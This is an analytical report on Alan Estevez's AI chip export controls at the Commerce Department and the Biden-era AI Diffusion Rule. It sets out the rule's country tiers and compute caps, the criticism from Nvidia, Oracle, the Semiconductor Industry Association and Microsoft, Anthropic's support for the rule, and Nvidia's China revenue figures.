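# Industry Criticism of Alan Estevez's Chip Export Controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

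## Estevez's chip controls and what the diffusion rule would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which goods, software and know-how companies may send abroad, and to whom. Under these rules, some sales require an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Alan Estevez ran BIS from April 2022 to January 2025. Under him, the bureau restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In the Biden administration's last full week, it also issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or diffusion rule, which would have extended the license requirement to the whole world. Chipmakers and cloud companies objected. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and later removed it.

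Estevez had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, where, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New BIS Chief Confirmed as Export Control Work Ramps Up*, he was the first career official to become assistant secretary for logistics and materiel readiness. He rose to principal deputy under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, then worked for a consulting firm until the Senate confirmed him on March 31, 2022. The bureau he took over was small for its new role. Estevez described its state in a public interview the day after he issued the diffusion rule, transcribed in *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He said that, apart from money for one new office, the bureau's budget had stayed roughly flat since 2010, while its licensing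 work had at least doubled.

### The controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS issued the first of Estevez's chip controls on October 7, 2022. It covered the best AI chips then on the market and the tools for making them, and it applied to all of China, whereas earlier restrictions had mostly named particular Chinese companies.

BIS controlled a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processor speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could keep selling to China by slowing a chip's interconnect below the limit without slowing its processor. It did so with the H800, a modified version of its H100. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Estevez at CSIS, noted that the Chinese company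 DeepSeek had used H800s to train a model that rivaled American ones on some measures.

Estevez conceded that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right." He said that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had either. They learned what makes a good AI chip partly by asking the companies that design them, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and the companies that train models on them. In October 2023 BIS switched to total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of those operations. BIS also removed interconnect speed from the test, so slowing a chip's interconnect no longer kept it under the limit.

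The next change, on December 2, 2024, dealt with China's efforts to make its own chips. Chinese factories could not buy the newest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Estevez explained that they were instead running older machines over the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. This wastes many chips, so a company that had to make a profit would avoid it, but a subsidized one can absorb the losses. BIS responded by tightening controls on chipmaking tools and targeting the Chinese firms that were copying foreign tools. Estevez said 120 toolmakers were on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods, and that the aim was to deny them components.

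Estevez did not expect these measures to stop China from building advanced models. He called export controls "a hurdle, a bump in the path" and said they were useful only if American companies kept innovating in the meantime.

### What BIS wanted from the diffusion rule

Chinese companies could get around controls that applied only to China in two ways. They could get chips through a firm in a third country, or they could rent computing power from a data center abroad, which is known as remote access. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the diffusion rule chiefly as an attempt to close these routes.

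In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described the rule's larger purpose as keeping the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI elsewhere. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed the commercial half of that purpose as a wish that "the world's AI runs on American rails." In the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS listed the dangers as military and intelligence uses of AI, help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS maintained that it was addressing "only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development", a claim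 that the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted and rejected in SIA (2025).

### Three groups of countries

BIS required a license for advanced AI chips going to any destination, but relaxed the requirement by country. The regulatory text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted 18 allies. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The other 12 were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark. Buyers there needed no license if their ultimate parent company was also headquartered in one of these countries or the United States, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany did not qualify. Buyers still had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to companies from outside the group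 for training the most advanced closed models, so the White House summary's promise of "no restrictions" on sales to the 18 was not quite accurate.

The rule was strictest for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would presume denial of applications for these destinations and for companies based in them, wherever those companies operated.

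All other countries were in the middle tier. Each could receive a cumulative 790 million TPP of licensed chips from 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval up to that amount and follow a "policy of denial" above it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count toward the limit.

TPP is hard to picture, so officials translated it into H100-equivalents, quantities of computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The White House gave the country cap as 50,000 advanced chips. Dividing 790 million by 50,000 gives 15,800 TPP a chip, and the other limits in the rule yield almost the same figure:

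| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's license-free purchases in a calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same country after a full increase under a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved national company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

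### The routes around the cap

Small orders were the simplest way for buyers in middle-tier countries to get chips. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, and none of it counted toward the national cap.

A government could also get up to double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances. The White House said these would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

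Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, data center operators whom BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that their chips came out of a separate allocation rather than the country's cap. A "national" validated end user could come from any country outside the arms-embargoed group and needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its allowance grew every quarter through 2026. The text is not quite consistent about whether the end user's government had to reach an arrangement with the United States. The guidelines attached to the rule made this a condition of eligibility, while the main provisions said only that BIS "may" seek assurances first.

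"Universal" status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, in practice mainly the big American cloud companies. One approval let such a company build data centers in any country outside the arms-embargoed group. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled computing power in the United States and the exempt countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. So an American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could put up to 70,000 of them in any one non-exempt country, such as Brazil or India, and no more than 250,000 in all such countries together.

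### Two orders under the rule

Suppose a bank in a middle-tier country orders 1,500 H100s for its own servers, a case much like one Estevez used at CSIS to argue that normal business would continue. At 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 23.7 million TPP, below the yearly limit of 26.9 million, so the bank needs no license and the order does not count against its country's cap. The bank must certify that it has not used up its limit, and the seller must send BIS a copy. The seller must also notify BIS before making any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 chips. This order would require that notice if it shipped all at once.

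The bank now has room for only about 200 more chips that year. If it orders another 1,500, most of them need a license and count toward the national cap. Buying through a subsidiary would not help, because BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company. If that parent were Chinese, the first order would not qualify for the exemption either.

If buyers in a middle-tier country wanted a total of 60,000 H100s, all through ordinary licenses, the chips would amount to 948 million TPP against a cap of 790 million. BIS would presume approval for about the first 50,000 chips and refuse the remaining 10,000 or so. It is less clear which buyers would go without. CSIS asked how BIS would choose between companies that applied at about the same time for the last of a country's allocation, and warned that firms might file before their deals were final to hold a place.

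Buyers in the country could have gotten all 60,000 chips in several ways. If the country's government reached an agreement that doubled the cap to 1.58 billion TPP, every order would fit. If an American cloud company with universal status put 20,000 of the chips in its own data center there, the other buyers would need only 40,000 under the cap. The 7 percent limit would require that company to own at least 286,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A single national validated end user could also take all 60,000, because its allowance for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, almost exactly 60,000 H100s.

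Under the small-order exemption, forty unrelated banks ordering 1,500 chips each would also bring in 60,000, with no licenses and none of the chips counting toward the cap. The cap was therefore much more a limit on large buyers that BIS had not vetted than on the number of chips in a country. That fits the stated purpose, since 1,500 chips in each of forty server rooms are of little use for training a frontier model. But the cap serves that purpose only if the forty banks really are separate customers. CSIS pointed out that a company at its limit might get another firm to buy for it, with BIS relying heavily on what buyers reported about themselves.

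### Security conditions and model weights

Validated end users got larger allowances but were closely supervised. Their data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's security standards for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. AGORA's copy of the guidelines also bans windows in the core server areas and requires either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff for past work with the governments or militaries of arms-embargoed countries, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. National validated end users also had to hand over lists of their customers and show that they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, for instance by timing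 signals to nearby servers.

The conditions also covered remote access. Without BIS's permission, a validated end user could not train one of the most advanced closed models outside the exempt countries, or rent chips to a company from outside those countries to train one. It could still rent out chips for running existing models.

BIS also placed controls on AI models themselves for the first time. It required an export license for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could still move such weights to secure facilities outside the arms-embargoed countries, but BIS would presumptively deny licenses for recipients based outside the United States and those allies. The same controls applied to weights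 that a company produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology.

BIS exempted models whose developers publish the weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold would therefore have risen each time someone published a stronger open model.

### The 120 days

BIS issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, a regulation that becomes law before the public comment period. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies could use some of the new exemptions as soon as BIS published it two days later. They did not have to comply with the new restrictions until May 15, 120 days after publication, which was also the deadline for comments. They had until January 15, 2026, to meet the main physical, cyber and personnel security standards.

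The first of those deadlines fell almost four months into the next presidency. Estevez said at CSIS that he was finishing rules before he left so that the new team would not lose months working out how to issue them. He called the diffusion rule "massive" and said the 120 days might give his successors "plenty of time to make adjustments if they want to do it."

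## What Nvidia, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to

Companies began criticizing the diffusion rule almost a month before BIS issued it, after a draft leaked. Oracle, Microsoft and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main lobby, accepted that export controls should keep advanced American technology from adversaries. They objected to extending the controls to the rest of the world and to how BIS had developed the rule.

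### Ordinary cloud computing

Oracle rents out computing power from data centers around the world, so the rule would have limited where it could grow. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, made the company's case in three blog posts. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, agreed that two uses of AI chips abroad needed controls: designing weapons of mass destruction and developing frontier models. But most chips in commercial clouds do neither, he argued. Banks use them to catch fraud, and software companies use them to add AI features to supply chain or customer service programs. He wrote that hundreds or thousands of data centers already ran such services with far too few chips to cause concern. Cloud companies also own and operate the chips they rent out, so they know where the chips are, and a site large enough to train a frontier model draws too much power to hide.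 Glueck wanted BIS to find out who controlled those very large sites and who their customers were, and to regulate only them.

This is a good argument that chips will not disappear from an American company's data center. It is weaker against remote access, where the danger is who rents the chips. Glueck more or less concedes this by proposing to identify the customers of large sites. Some of his complaints were also about the draft. He called its exemption for small orders "essentially a null set", but the published rule let each buyer in a middle-tier country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

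Larger cloud operators would have needed validated end user status, which required meeting the FedRAMP High security standard, and Glueck thought this too demanding. The government designed FedRAMP High for its own sensitive data, and commercial data centers have little reason to meet it. In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) added that no data center abroad met the standard, because one provision requires a location under US jurisdiction.

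Glueck also calculated that a company with universal status would reach its 25 percent limit for middle-tier countries in three and a half of them. This is true only if the company puts the maximum 7 percent in each. A company with a million H100-equivalents could instead spread its 25 percent evenly, putting about 1,750 in each of the 143 middle-tier countries he counted.

His better point was that these percentages had little to do with risk. A company could send more chips abroad if it installed more in the United States for video games or office software, even though a given number of chips in Brazil would be just as dangerous as before. This makes no sense for a rule meant only to keep chips from China, but it makes more sense given the administration's other aim of keeping most of the infrastructure for frontier AI at home.

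Glueck said the rule would shrink the global market for American chip firms by 80 percent. He gave no calculation for this figure, and the United States and the 18 exempt allies would have remained open to those firms.

### Gaming PCs, quotas and wafers

Nvidia stood to lose sales wherever a cap took effect. On the day BIS issued the rule, Nvidia published a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". He accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" and said that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. He did not name a product or explain how the rule would rig the market.

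The Semiconductor Industry Association's members account for 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue. In the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its president, John Neuffer, warned of lasting damage from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors." Three months later, the association told BIS in detailed comments that the controls applied regardless of a cluster's size or purpose and covered older chips already used in gaming, education and agriculture (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

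The association pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. It expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block rivals. It also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. This could happen only if the company bought under ordinary licenses, because chips bought by a company with universal status did not count toward the cap. Only a few large cloud companies could expect to get universal status, and the association objected to that too, fearing a "global oligopoly" that shut out smaller American providers.

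Several of its requests were for repairs to the text:

- BIS should use the country groups already in the export regulations instead of a new list. The association complained that the new list put "more than twenty" NATO allies in the middle tier. The correct number is 19, including Poland and Czechia.
- The caps should allow for one-for-one replacement of failed equipment.
- The small-order exemption should cover sales through distributors when the manufacturer knows the final customer.
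- The separate exemption for developing and producing chips should extend to repair and refurbishment.
- BIS should define "headquartered", since a buyer's treatment depended on where its parent company was.

The association also thought the small-order limit would soon be out of date, because some members' chips had almost quadrupled in TPP within two years. A chip with four times the TPP of an H100 would cut the yearly allowance from 1,700 chips to about 425. Those 425 chips would provide the same total computing power, so the limit would constrain ordinary customers only if their computing needs also grew, which the association expected.

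The Semiconductor Industry Association also objected that unfinished chips could be counted more than once toward country caps. Days after the diffusion rule, BIS published another rule that presumed advanced silicon wafers were destined for data centers unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. A wafer may go from a factory in one country to a packaging plant in a second and a testing plant in a third, and each country's total would include it. In the association's example, wafers with 0.9 million TPP of computing power counted as 2.7 million. A country with a large packaging industry could therefore exhaust its cap without gaining a working data center.

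Microsoft wanted a narrower change. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025), it asked the new administration to keep the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on how customers used AI, but to drop the caps. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year and had data centers in many middle-tier countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates. It argued that a cap does harm long before a country reaches it, because customers choosing a cloud provider want to know that they can buy more computing power in a few years, and under the rule Microsoft could not promise that.

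### How a cap could help Chinese chipmakers

All of these critics predicted that the rule would help China. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, wrote that it guaranteed the loss of most of the world's advanced AI deployments to Chinese companies. The next day, five trade associations made the prediction more cautiously in a letter to the White House, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). They thought countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East could read the caps as an attempt to hold them back, and turn to "Chinese state-linked companies eager to fill the void."

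In this argument, companies in a middle-tier country would turn to China, the obvious alternative supplier of computing power, if their country reached its cap, if they feared it would, or if they tired of waiting for licenses. Chinese chips are slower, but AI work divides well among many chips, so buyers could make up the difference by using more of them. Glueck called this "Mario's Law", after the video game character, because gamers were using graphics chips long before AI developers were. The Chinese government could subsidize the price, as Glueck said it had when Huawei took over Africa's telecom market. In February he wrote that foreign demand would "relieve the PRC from needing to directly subsidize Chinese manufacturers", who could put the revenue into better chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association added that foreign customers would start to "design out" American technology,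 which would make them harder to win back.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, quotes him as saying that the industry was already being pushed out of China and that the rule would force it to "similarly retreat from the rest of the world." Huang also said Huawei was already building AI data centers in third countries.

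None of this would happen unless middle-tier buyers first ran short of American chips, and the administration denied that they would. The White House said the rule "streamlines licensing hurdles for both large and small chip orders". In Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*, an unnamed senior official says that even small orders had often faced long licensing delays, which the new exemption would remove. The rule could therefore make American suppliers more attractive to a bank that wanted a few hundred chips, but the critics' argument is about governments and data center companies that wanted tens of thousands.

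The argument that buyers would turn to China also depends on China having enough chips to export, which Glueck mostly took for granted. The Semiconductor Industry Association was more careful and asked BIS to base its controls on a verifiable assessment of whether buyers could get comparable foreign products in sufficient quantity. The association meant this to restrain BIS, but the assessment could have supported the controls if Huawei had few chips to spare.

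Estevez did not really address Mario's Law when a reporter asked him at CSIS about the criticism that China could get the same results by running chips in parallel. He took the question to be about a loophole in the licensing process and said he knew of none.

### Whether BIS had to consult anyone

The critics objected at least as strongly to how the rule was made. Finkle said that the administration had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review." Neuffer complained that it was "being rushed out the door" days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. On January 13, 2025, six business associations wrote to President Biden, copying Estevez. In the letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they objected that BIS had neither proposed the rule for comment nor consulted industry and academia, and that the next administration would have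 to fix any mistakes in a rule it had not helped write. They asked Biden to stop BIS from publishing more last-minute rules.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before finalizing it. An agency needs a legal justification, such as an emergency, to skip these steps, and companies can sue if it has none. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted BIS's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS therefore did not need an emergency to issue an interim final rule, and companies could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge it in court.

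The 2018 act requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the export regulations, and to explain the reason for the change. This provision gives the committees no power to approve or block the change. The act did not require Congress to review the rule, if that is what Finkle meant, and he did not allege that the administration had failed to notify the committees.

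In their December letter, the five associations also made a legal complaint that officials, as they understood it, had classed the rule as "not economically significant". They pointed out that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold that would have required public participation. That threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the size of the industry it regulates, but the rule probably met it anyway. Breaking Defense cites a White House estimate that 1,700 advanced chips cost tens of millions of dollars, so ten lost orders of that size would reach the threshold. However, the threshold came from an executive order on how the government reviews its own rules, and companies cannot enforce such an order in court.

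The interim final rule broke no legal requirement to consult. The January letter accused the administration of abandoning "time-honored regulatory norms and export control best practices," but did not really claim that the rule broke such a requirement.

The critics had a better case on consultation. Several agencies took part in the process, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), but companies learned of the text mainly from leaks. At CSIS, Estevez replied, "I talk to those companies all the time. They know where I stand," referring to Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the AI developers. He said he saw nothing wrong with companies lobbying against him, and that he weighed the damage to them because a control that hurt American innovation would itself be a security risk. In a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*,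 he said his team's checklist for every major control included the impact on industry.

Estevez did not say at CSIS that he had shown companies a draft of this rule, which would have been different from regular contact with them. A comment period tends to catch problems like the treatment of repairs, distributors and half-finished wafers. BIS's mistake with the 2022 chip threshold was similar.

Estevez defended the timing by saying that the work was ready and that a new team could have lost months. He thought most of the rules he was finishing had support in both parties. The diffusion rule had little bipartisan support, so he relied on the 120 days his successors would have in which to change it.

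Those 120 days were partly a concession to the critics. When Glueck attacked the draft in early January, it gave companies only 60 days, and he mocked the term "interim final rule", saying such a rule is "every bit final." Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that he understood BIS had lengthened the comment period because of industry's concerns. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she hoped the next administration would take "full advantage" of it. But the Semiconductor Industry Association noticed that the comment period ended on the day the restrictions began, so BIS could not consider the last comments in time unless it moved the date. The association therefore filed a month early.

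Estevez himself told The Wire China that the rule's method was sound but that he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule". He did not say which ones.

### Anthropic's support for the rule

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted BIS to keep the rule and tighten it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed that April, noted that American AI developers could not get as many chips as they wanted. Anthropic's interests differed from Nvidia's because chips that Nvidia sold abroad were unavailable to Anthropic and its American rivals.

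Anthropic and Glueck drew opposite conclusions from this shortage. Anthropic argued that if advanced chips were scarce everywhere and Chinese ones were much worse, a country that wanted large-scale computing power would have to invest in American infrastructure and accept American controls. By its figures, matching the computing speed of one Nvidia GB200 would take about 3.2 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, which would draw twice as much electricity. Mario's Law therefore holds, but with the added expense of more chips and electricity. A country with cheap power might accept that expense if Huawei could make enough chips.

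Anthropic urged the administration not to pause the rule while revising it, because it expected Chinese firms to stockpile chips during the delay. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Anthropic also asked BIS to lower the limit on license-free chips from 1,700, which it valued at about $40 million, because smugglers could exploit the exemption. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host more than 50,000 chips from US companies. It was close to the critics in wanting more money for BIS, as Microsoft did, and in thinking that countries with good security should be able to move up a tier.

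According to Nolan, an Nvidia spokesperson responded publicly by accusing Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" and ridiculed its examples of smuggling as "tall tales". The examples included processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters.

Anthropic had news reports for both smuggling stories, but Nvidia's criticism of the first was reasonable, because the report cited for the pregnancy bump concerned about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. The lobster shipment did contain Nvidia graphics chips. Anthropic also cited a case of 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, or around $230 a chip, about a hundredth of the price of an H100. The most important case was in Singapore, where, by Anthropic's account, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The worldwide license requirement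 was supposed to stop smuggling through third countries on that scale.

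## Estevez's replies and the evidence on lost sales and Chinese competition

Estevez answered the companies mainly in two interviews, at CSIS in January 2025 and with The Wire China in 2026. He now advises clients at the law firm Covington & Burling, but his position has barely changed. Two of his disagreements with the industry are partly factual: how much revenue the controls cost American firms, and whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers.

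### How he weighed security against sales

At CSIS, Estevez called national security his "North Star". He said AI would improve military command, targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons. He told The Wire China that the Pentagon never wants to send American forces into a fair fight, and that access to the best chips now matters the way better radar does.

He also counted damage to American innovation as a security risk, and before each major control his team went through six questions:

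1. What is BIS trying to achieve?
2. Is the control likely to achieve it?
3. Can BIS enforce it?
4. What will it do to industry?
5. Does the United States need its allies to join?
6. How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

Estevez never said how large a loss to industry would outweigh a gain in security, so it is hard to tell how much the fourth question counted. He gave The Wire China one example where it seems to have mattered. He considered restricting every majority-owned subsidiary of companies on the Entity List, as the Trump administration later set out to do, but decided against it. He said some subsidiaries were harmless and that stopping sales to them could hurt American and allied markets, and even national security.

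He was less sympathetic to the complaint that the rules were harsher on American firms than on foreign ones. For example, the rules bar American companies, but not Dutch and Japanese ones, from servicing chipmaking machines in China. Estevez said his negotiations had brought the allies "close to parity", though he granted that American companies were at a disadvantage in some places. He cared more about stopping major repairs than routine servicing, which he thought Chinese engineers could do themselves.

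### Why he thought sales to China would not last

The industry argued for keeping China dependent on American technology. Estevez called this "a specious argument", because Beijing had announced its Made in China 2025 plan for industrial self-sufficiency in 2015, seven years before his first chip controls. He argued that Chinese firms learn a technology, undercut the foreign suppliers and take over the market, so American companies could sell chips to China only until Chinese companies could replace them. At CSIS, Allen drew a parallel with electric vehicles, an industry China built even though the United States had no export controls on them.

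Estevez conceded that the controls probably irritated Beijing and confirmed its belief in self-sufficiency, but said the intelligence he had read indicated that they were not speeding up its move in that direction. Nobody outside the government can check that claim. The 2015 plan is public, but it shows only what Beijing wanted. Chinese cloud companies were still buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers ten years later, so they evidently did not share the government's preference. Controls that deny them those chips could therefore still speed up the move to domestic ones.

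He also argued that a Chinese model running on American chips is "a Chinese stack at that point". A stack is the layers of an AI system, from chips through software to models. The industry wants developers to depend on American chips because those who write software for Nvidia's chips are customers Huawei does not have. Estevez cares about the finished model, which the Chinese military could use whoever made the chips. They can both be right about their own layer, but they disagree about which layer matters more.

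Estevez had less to say about revenue. When The Wire China asked about companies needing Chinese sales to pay for research, he quoted Commerce Secretary Raimondo's line that "Democracy is good for business", which does not answer the question. He gave a better answer in January 2026, in remarks on Covington's website, when he said that companies could sell in many other countries: "It's a big world out there." This is a reasonable defense of the controls on China, but an awkward one for Estevez because the diffusion rule he issued put limits on many of those other countries.

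Estevez told The Wire China that a control has no further purpose once Chinese companies can make an equally good product. He thought they had not reached that point in 2026, because they had to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, use worse software and more electricity, and pay more.

### His later defense of the diffusion rule

Estevez told The Wire China that the main parts of the diffusion rule "were not to decrease the volume of chips." A vetted company in a country with an American agreement could get more chips than it was likely to need in a short time. In return, it had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access, which he still considered good policy.

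Estevez worried more about remote access, which broke no American export rule, than about smuggling, because he doubted that smugglers could bring in enough chips to matter. Remote access was also his main concern about the Middle East. He said that BIS's 175 or so enforcement officers were too few to stop a chip made outside the United States from going legally to one country and then illegally to another.

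Estevez was right about chip volume for companies approved by BIS, since one such company could have received about six times a country's ordinary cap by 2027, but he was describing the most generous route. The country caps and the limits on how much computing power American cloud companies could place abroad restricted volume no matter how secure the foreign sites were, and keeping frontier infrastructure close to home was one of the administration's stated aims.

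Microsoft proposed dropping the caps but keeping the security standards. This would have preserved most of what Estevez defended a year later, though it is unclear whether he would have accepted it.

### Nvidia's revenue from China

The diffusion rule never came into force in practice, so its cost is unknown and Glueck's 80 percent prediction remains untested. The controls on China did take effect, and Nvidia's accounts give some idea of their cost.

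The annual figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of Nvidia's annual report. The quarterly figures come from the company's report for the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), except those for the two April quarters, which are the half-year totals minus the July-quarter figures.

| Period | China, including Hong Kong | All countries | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
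| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | $44.1 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $4.0 billion | $46.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | $96.2 billion | 8% |

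In the year to January 2023, Nvidia reported $5.8 billion in revenue from China, 21 percent of its $27.0 billion total. It sorted sales by country differently then, so the figure is only roughly comparable.

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in Estevez's last full year, and China's share of its revenue hardly changed. It did this by designing chips that fell just inside his limits, first the H800 and then the H20. Nvidia could presumably have sold more, at higher prices, if it had been free to offer its best chips, though nobody knows how much more. But the sales it did make are hard to reconcile with the idea that Estevez shut it out of China.

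The sharp fall came in April 2025, when the Trump administration began to require a license for the H20. Revenue from Chinese customers dropped by 59 percent from one quarter to the next, though Nvidia's total revenue rose. The drop may slightly exaggerate the lasting damage if Chinese firms had stocked up before the restriction. Separately from the lost sales, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts that it had already bought or promised to buy and could no longer use. The administration licensed some H20 sales that August, but they brought in only about $60 million.

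By 2026 Beijing's restrictions were a large part of Nvidia's difficulty selling in China. Washington had licensed small amounts of a better chip, the H200, for sale to particular Chinese customers, but Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted these sales and that the company had shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed. Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion. Washington also required the chips to pass through the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25 percent import tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers.

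Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion Nvidia earned worldwide. Announcing the results, Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang's departure, said Nvidia would ship no more of these chips to China.

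The table overstates how many AI chips reached China. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, even if the goods go elsewhere. Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026. The other $7 billion from Chinese customers must have come from other products or from goods sent to other countries.

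Estevez's test was whether a control hurt a company enough to damage innovation, and Nvidia is far from that point. It spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62 percent more than a year earlier, and almost $40 billion on share buybacks. It was also short of supply, so losing sales in China did not necessarily reduce its total sales. The unsold H20s were an exception, because Nvidia had made them for the Chinese market.

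### Costs to other American suppliers

Nvidia is a poor guide to the rest of the industry, because few companies have had other customers waiting to buy everything they could make. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied a broader group in the New York Fed paper *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, comparing American suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls with similar firms that had no such customers.

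The affected suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not target. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' profitability, employment and bank borrowing all declined.

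This is better evidence for the industry's argument about research budgets than anything in Nvidia's accounts. But it is limited as evidence about Estevez, because the study mostly covers restrictions on named Chinese companies, many imposed before he took office, while his chip thresholds applied to a whole country. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of future losses, not a year's lost sales, and they made it before most of the AI boom.

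### Huawei's output and market share

In January 2025, Allen described Huawei's production as badly constrained. Citing someone who had spoken to people in its supply chain, he said SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month and only about 20 percent of the chips were usable. He concluded, "The alternative to American AI chips is no AI chips." Estevez agreed but warned against complacency.

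Allen's conclusion was too strong even on his own numbers. If about 60 large chips fit on a wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 240,000 usable chips at that rate, or 1.4 million in half a year. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two such chips in each processor, so that would be enough for about 700,000 processors. The true number would have been lower, since SMIC made fewer wafers and had other products to make. Poor yields made Huawei's chips expensive and limited their number, but did not come close to eliminating them.

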